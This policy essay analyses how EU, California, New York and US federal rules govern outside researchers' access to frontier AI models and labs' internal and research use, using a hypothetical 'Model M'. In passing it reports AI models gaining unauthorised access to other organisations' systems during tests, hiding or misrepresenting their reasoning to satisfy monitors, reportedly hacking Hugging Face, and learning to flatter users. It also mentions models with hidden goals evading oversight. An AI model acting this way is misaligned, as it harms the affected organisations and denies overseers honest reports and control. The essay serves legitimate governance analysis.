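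**Article 40 of the Digital Services Act** gives approved researchers access to data held by very large online platforms and search engines. These are services that the European Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can then require the company to provide the data. They must:

- belong to a research organisation, defined as in EU copyright law
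- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who is funding the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, or measures to reduce them
- promise to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time

This combines all the usual tests for research except the stage of the work. That is demanding, but it suits a rule that gives outsiders access to a company's data.

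The company can ask the regulator to change a request if the company doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Researchers have been able to apply since October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A lighter procedure covers data that is already public, and non-profits that aren't research organisations can use it.

Article 40's main weakness for AI is its scope. It gives access to a platform's data but not to a model, and a lab that only sells a model to software developers doesn't run a platform. The article can still apply to AI that is part of a designated service. Harrington and Vermeulen report that two non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft for data on how the public used Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

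**Article 92 of the AI Act** lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself. It can do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It can demand access through the company's API or by other means, including the source code, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, but they must be independent of every AI provider. Researchers can't apply to use this power for their own studies, so if a university group finds a worrying result, the AI Office decides whether to investigate.

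The Code of Practice comes closest to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has not. Signatories with systemic-risk models agree to have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants.

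Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for what they publish. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company needs the evaluators' permission to train on the tests.

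These terms are good, but they cover only the people the company selects. A signatory can also leave the Code if it shows that it complies with the Act in some other way, and the Act itself doesn't mention evaluators' right to publish.

### Non-profit evaluators and rival labs

These rules each define independence differently, so the same applicant can pass under one and fail under another.

| Applicant | Article 40 (non-public data) | Article 92 (appointed expert) | Code of Practice (evaluator) |
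|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Yes, if it meets the other conditions | Possible | Possible |
| Non-profit evaluator such as METR | Only if research is its primary goal | Possible | Possible |
| Rival lab's safety team | No | No | Unclear |

METR has a reasonable claim to be a research organisation, since it is a non-profit that publishes studies of AI models, but a regulator might decide that its main goal is to assess risk for companies and the public. METR doesn't accept payment from labs for evaluations, but it has used free access and computing credits, and somebody would have to decide whether these compromise its independence from commercial interests. An evaluator that charged labs for its work would have more trouble qualifying. Harrington and Vermeulen note that the EU's definition can also exclude campaigning groups that do good research, because they have aims other than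 science.

A rival lab's safety team would clearly not qualify under Articles 40 and 92. The Code, however, mainly requires evaluators to be independent of the company they evaluate, and a competitor is. Read literally, that requirement might let OpenAI's safety researchers apply to test Claude, but Anthropic could set criteria that excluded them.

Competing labs can give each other access for safety research, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already done. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, including the ban on building competing products, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month the two companies published results from safety tests of each other's models, for which each had relaxed some of its own safeguards. Few outsiders know as much about how such models fail as a rival's safety team, but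 that team's employer would also like to know how the other company fixes the failures.

### The labs' reasons for limits

Misuse is the best reason for restricting access. A published method of defeating safeguards helps criminals until the company fixes the weakness, and a model without safeguards can do damage even when the people using it are honest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during tests that an outside partner had built. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

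Attackers can also steal from evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

These incidents are a better reason to impose security conditions than to refuse access. At a public hacking event in 2023, several labs let people test models without being banned for offensive prompts, and the organisers kept the testing on secure laptops. Anthropic has METR's evaluators work on Anthropic's equipment, which lowers the risk of theft but makes the evaluators more dependent on the company. Outside scrutiny can also reveal accidents. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents missed a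 set of transcripts that included one of the four cases, and the company found them only while gathering material to share with METR.

Distillation, or copying a model by training another on its answers, is a more commercial concern. Limiting the number of questions, or the size of any model trained on the answers, would address much of this concern without stopping a university from training a small detector. The current bans are broader than the danger because they depend on what counts as competition, and the company is free to interpret that. Anthropic also keeps details of its computing power and training private because they are commercially sensitive. This secrecy protects the company's lead, and researchers have less reason to accept it than secrecy about how to build a weapon.

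Privacy matters most when researchers study how people use a model. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that none of the six developers shared information even about general trends in use. To answer an outsider's questions, a company could use software to classify users' chats, as OpenAI did for its own study of emotional conversations, and release only the totals. The outsider would have to trust the company's software or have someone independent check it.

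### The group studying Model M

In September the university group wants to know how easily a persistent user can get dangerous medical advice from the lab's model. The group opens an ordinary account. Its questions are lawful, but they probably break the lab's terms because the group is trying to defeat the safeguards. It should ask for written permission before it starts. If the lab doesn't reply, the group can risk losing the account or ask only questions an ordinary patient might ask.

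If the researchers train their program for spotting dangerous advice on Model M's answers, terms like OpenAI's exception for classifiers would let them use the program themselves but not release it with their paper. The lab might waive that restriction, particularly since it wants to add the program to its product.

If the lab offers biomedical organisations a less restricted version of its model, the group may qualify because it studies medicine. Colleagues who study flattery wouldn't qualify, although they need the model to comply with their requests just as much. If the lab has signed the Code, both groups could apply as independent evaluators. If accepted, they would get free access, protection from retaliation and a limit on how long the lab could delay their papers. The professor in charge would probably be turned down if she owns shares in the lab.

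Article 40 would help with a different question, such as how often people in the EU ask Model M about medicines. It applies only if Model M is part of a service that the Commission has designated. The university meets the definition of a research organisation, and a public grant would support its claim to independence. If the lab had given the group free credits for the study, the group would have to disclose that, and the regulator might ask what the lab expected in return.

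The lab may also offer a contract that gives the group access to internal test results in exchange for the right to review the paper. The group should insist on the right to say what the lab has removed, as METR could. It should also ask the lab to keep the September version of Model M available. Labs often update their models and filters, so when a journal's referees ask the group to repeat an experiment in the spring, the model that gave the dangerous advice may no longer be available outside the company.

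## Rules that apply whether or not work is called research

An American laboratory that wants to keep Ebola virus must register with the federal health department, regardless of who employs its researchers, who pays for their work or whether they will publish. University groups often have to answer those questions to get access to an AI lab's model. Universities, companies and government agencies all need the same certificate to keep the virus, even if they never plan to sell anything. They must submit plans for security, safe handling and emergencies, and the Attorney General checks applicants for security risks.

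*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) treats this rule as a precedent for governing AI models inside the companies that build them. The government can list dangerous germs by name, but it can't list models nobody has trained yet. Legislators have instead attached duties mainly to computing power or to dangerous abilities.

### Computing power and dangerous abilities

*California SB 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes to an earlier model. The law therefore covers a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, even though neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

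A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A lab knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need, and calling the run research doesn't change the total. But computing power is a crude measure of danger. The threshold covers a huge model with no unusual abilities but not a smaller one that is very good at hacking. A lab could also train a small model on a large one's answers, and SB 53 doesn't clearly count the large model's training towards the small one's total. Yew and colleagues cite earlier criticism that companies can game the computing thresholds in the EU AI Act.

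Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of how well they can hack. These tests can catch a small model that is good at hacking, but not a model whose only dangerous skill is helping to make biological weapons.

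A lab also can't be sure in advance whether a model will be covered, because the threshold is secret and the model can't be tested until it exists. Testing may not reveal everything about some models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or given a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors.

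California combines the two approaches. Computing power determines which models the law covers, and each large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe. Coverage is therefore predictable, but each developer sets its own thresholds for those abilities.

### Internal use in California

SB 53 defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, change or copy a model, or combine it with other software. A company's own staff aren't a third party, so internal use isn't deployment. Many other laws and bills use the word more broadly. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and EU texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could include internal use. Colorado's AI law, for example, defines it as using a high-risk system.

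California chose the narrower definition but wrote separate duties for internal use, which avoids the EU's dispute over whether a lab supplies a model by giving it to its own staff. A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it reviews the risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally"
- explain how it protects unreleased weights and manages the risk that a model in internal use will evade oversight
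- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses

These duties apply equally to a model that writes training code and one that drafts contracts for the legal department. However, the law doesn't require state permission for either use, and it doesn't define "extensively".

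All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including incidents during internal use. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to Mills, unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, the site where researchers share models. A break-in like that would probably count only if someone was hurt, the damage exceeded $1 billion, or the model had deceived its developer to get around controls and this made a catastrophe materially more likely.

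The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access to a model for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. A company can therefore let an outside evaluator such as METR test an unreleased model without first having to publish the transparency report that the law requires at deployment. Without this exclusion, companies would have a reason to keep evaluators out until launch.

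The exclusion also reintroduces a purpose test. A lab could give a new model to selected customers, study what they do with it and call the arrangement an evaluation. The statute doesn't specify whether the lab's purpose or the customer's counts. The lab would have a weak case if customers were paying for a "research preview" and using it for their ordinary work, but a better one if it had recruited volunteers to look for faults.

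Incident reporting has a similar exclusion. A developer doesn't have to report a model's deception if it happened in an evaluation designed to produce deception. Researchers can therefore build deceptive models like the ones in *Sleeper Agents* without reporting each deception. If a model was deceptive during routine coding work, the developer might have to report it.

### New York's exemption for universities

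New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but exempts academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original bill wasn't specific enough about large models, so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, which she signed in March 2026, give the state's financial regulator broad powers to make and enforce rules.

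The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk says it will require developers of frontier models to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents. The original bill applied only to models that had cost more than $100 million in computing, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model.

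According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the main difference for researchers is that New York exempts accredited colleges and universities "engaged in academic research", along with Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research in the state. California has no such exemption, and its revenue test wouldn't exclude a university that takes in billions of dollars a year, as some do.

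Few universities are likely to need the exemption soon, because few can pay for training on this scale. A university that trained such a model could probably keep the exemption while it studied the model, but might lose it if it sold access.

A company that acquired the model couldn't rely on the exemption, because it isn't a university. It might still avoid the duties if New York, like California, defines a developer by who trained the model. A frontier lab would already be a developer because of its own models, but a small company that bought a model and never trained one might not be. Legislators could cover such a company by putting the duties on whoever controls the weights.

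### Government access before release

The June 2026 order told officials to design a voluntary framework for covered models. Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government helps choose which partners get early access. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or approval for developing, publishing or releasing models.

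Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that nothing in the order required them to. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

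In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner's open questions include which models are covered, who can see the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

Conner had already argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government's actions together amount to a licensing system, although no single one created it, because every lab has seen what can happen to a company that resists. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited for the government's agreement before a wider release in July.

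People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval system in practice. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* places the order in a wider pattern of government by broad executive discretion. In early June, Olaizola Rosenblat's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) made the opposite complaint, that the order set up a workable structure but did not make it mandatory.

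Conner's description fits what happened to GPT-5.6, but it rests on the treatment of two companies over one summer. A lab that refuses to take part breaks no published rule. A proper licensing system would give the lab published conditions to meet and a decision it could challenge in court. Labs currently bear many of the burdens of licensing without those protections. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to disclosure and judicial review.

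Calling a release research makes no difference under the order, which, unlike California's law, has no exclusion for evaluation. If a university safety group counts as a trusted partner, the lab may be expected to show a covered model to the government first, and the government may help decide whether the group gets early access. This could delay independent testing that would help the government judge the model.

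### Proposals for internal deployment

Stix and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, worried mainly about two dangers. A model with hidden goals could help build its successor without anyone noticing, or a company could secretly use a powerful model to gain economic or political power that no government could check.

Under one proposal, companies would extend their safety policies to internal use. An internal team would test a model for dangerous abilities and deception before staff could use it, and send the results to an oversight board. The board would decide whether to allow internal use, who could have access and for what purposes. Before internal use began, the company would also describe the model's abilities and safeguards to selected government agencies. It would also plan with the government for emergencies.

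Under the proposals, a company has to act only once a model reaches a defined level of danger, which Stix and colleagues call a tripwire. Ordinary experiments could continue. The main weakness is that the companies would run the whole system. Even a board of outside experts would be appointed by the company whose plans it might have to block, and the proposals include no penalty for ignoring it. Stix and colleagues accept that governments may need to step in later.

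### Permission in phases

American chemicals law regulates a new substance more strictly as more people are exposed to it. According to Stix and colleagues, a company making small quantities solely for research doesn't have to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but it must assess the health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with the substance.

If a company then wants to test the substance in a limited market, it has to persuade the EPA that this won't create an unreasonable risk. Its application must give the maximum quantity, the maximum number of people who could receive the substance or be exposed to it, and the length of the trial. It must also explain how the trial differs from both research and full commercial production.

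A similar system for AI might have four steps:

| Step | Who or what is exposed | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated testing | A few researchers | Assess the risks and warn the people involved |
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own systems | Give a regulator test results and limits on use |
| Limited outside use | A fixed number of users for a fixed time | Get permission, using evidence from internal use |
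| General release | Anyone | Get permission again and keep reporting incidents |

The number of people using an AI model is a poor measure of exposure, because ten researchers could run thousands of copies and let them rewrite the code that trains the model's successor. Limits on internal use would therefore have to cover how many copies may run, what they may change and whether they may work on the next model.

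The lightest category in chemicals law still depends partly on whether work is called research, since the EPA reserves it for work done "solely" for research and development. An AI regulator could instead base its lightest category on whether the system is isolated. An engineer testing an AI sales assistant on a disconnected machine would then face the same rules as a scientist studying AI deception on one.

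### Exemptions earned by conditions

A regulator could also keep a research exemption but offer it to anyone who met certain conditions, including a frontier lab. Three conditions would cover much of what makes research worth exempting:

- **Containment:** only named people can use the model, and it can't reach the internet or the company's main code.
- **Independent review:** someone the lab can't overrule reads the plan before the experiment starts.
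- **Publication:** the lab publishes the results within a fixed time, and gives any details that would be dangerous to publish to the reviewer.

Data protection authorities already look for independence and verifiable results when they decide whether work is scientific research. But here the lab would have to meet every condition, and would lose the exemption if it stopped meeting one. Officials wouldn't need to decide whether the company sincerely wanted knowledge or hoped to make money.

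This design suits separate experiments better than a flagship model, which few labs would be willing to isolate or describe in full. It also lets a lab use the findings in its next product, so it fits rules about dangerous models better than rules meant to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Small groups might struggle to find a qualified reviewer, and a reviewer paid by the lab would need protection from being dropped after an unwelcome decision.

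### Models that never leave the company

Most rules on AI products are based on the assumption that a company will eventually release its best model. In November 2026, Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought researchers could work out how to control them, while others wanted to stop training new models.

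Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. The employees were anonymous, so it's hard to know how common their views are. But labs can clearly get a great deal out of unreleased models. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

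The rules and proposals would treat such a model very differently:

| Rule or proposal | What happens if the lab never releases the model |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed, because the Act doesn't mention internal deployment |
| SB 53 | The safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports are still required, but not the public transparency report |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably similar, if the lab develops or operates the model at least partly in New York |
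| June 2026 order | The lab can ask whether the model is covered, but the 30-day access period has no release date to count back from |
| Stix and colleagues | The company tests the model, and its board decides who may use it |
| Permission in phases | The lab must file its tests and limits before staff use the model |
| Exemption by conditions | Ordinary duties apply unless the lab contains the model, accepts review and publishes |

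SB 53 is the strongest of these rules already in force, but the public would learn little from it about an internal model. The risk summaries are confidential, and companies can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised information about incidents once a year. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which matters more for a model that no outsider can test.

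A lab could make money from a model without deploying it as California defines the term. If staff used the model to design drugs and the lab sold the designs, customers would get the model's output but no access to the model, so the lab wouldn't have to publish a transparency report. It would probably have to publish one if it sold a chemistry service that passed customers' questions to the model.

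### Model M under these rules

Suppose training Model M took 2 × 10^26 operations and the lab's revenue is far above $500 million. SB 53 applies from January, when training starts. In March, researchers begin using Model M to write training code. Whether or not this counts as research, the lab has to follow its published framework and include any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use in its next summary to the state.

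Under the phased design, the lab would have to file test results before the researchers started, and a regulator might limit what Model M could change without human approval. The lab couldn't qualify for an exemption by meeting conditions for this work, because a model that edits the main training code isn't contained. If someone independent had reviewed the plan, the lab could qualify for one for the safety team's April experiment, in which a small copy of Model M on an isolated machine learned to flatter users.

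The May test is the hardest case under SB 53. The lab gives two versions of the model to 1% of its users, who are third parties, but it can argue that its primary purpose is to evaluate Model M. Because the users only want help with their work, it is safer for the lab to publish the transparency report before the test. The phased design would handle this case more easily, because the lab would ask permission for a fixed number of users and a fixed period, and nobody would need to decide whether the test was an evaluation or a launch.

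Publishing the June paper doesn't count as deployment, but releasing the weights would. If the lab cancelled the July launch and kept Model M for its staff, SB 53's duties on internal use would still apply. The federal government might never see the model under the June order, even if it were better at hacking than any model on sale.

### Burdens, delays and outdated thresholds

Rules that apply whether or not work is called research could burden universities more than companies, since professors don't have compliance departments. SB 53 largely avoids this through its computing threshold. It also appears not to cover a group that adapts someone else's large model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A test based on a model's capabilities would cover more academics. A small group that trained a model to find software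 flaws might need the same security as a frontier lab. That would be expensive, but it would be hard to call unfair if a thief could do equal damage with either model. Public funding for secure computing would be better than an exemption.

Harmless experiments could also be delayed while labs wait for approval. SB 53 avoids that by requiring reports instead of permission, but this leaves the state with no power under the Act to stop a dangerous use beforehand. A phased system would cause some delay, so its first step should need no approval. It could still work better for many experiments than research ethics rules do, because a lab would need less permission to try a new chatbot personality on a few users than to give it to everyone.

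None of these rules requires approval for an ordinary paper, and a condition that labs publish their results would encourage more papers. Publishing model weights is a harder case. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) describes it as unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free speech protections. Secret rules increase the risk to publication, because a scientist who can't find out which models are covered may decide not to release a harmless one.

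Thresholds go out of date. As training methods improve, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may become as dangerous as one above that threshold is today, while cheaper computing may push more ordinary models above it. California requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York's regulator may be able to respond faster, depending on how far its rule-making powers extend. The federal government can revise its classified tests at any time, but developers may not learn that the threshold has changed until they ask about a particular model.

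In its review, California's department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, whether the definitions are simple, and whether outsiders can check them. A threshold based on computing power meets the first two criteria better than one based on ability, and an auditor with access to a lab's records can check how much computing power it used. To cover small, dangerous models as well, a legislator could keep the computing threshold and add a test of abilities for models below it.
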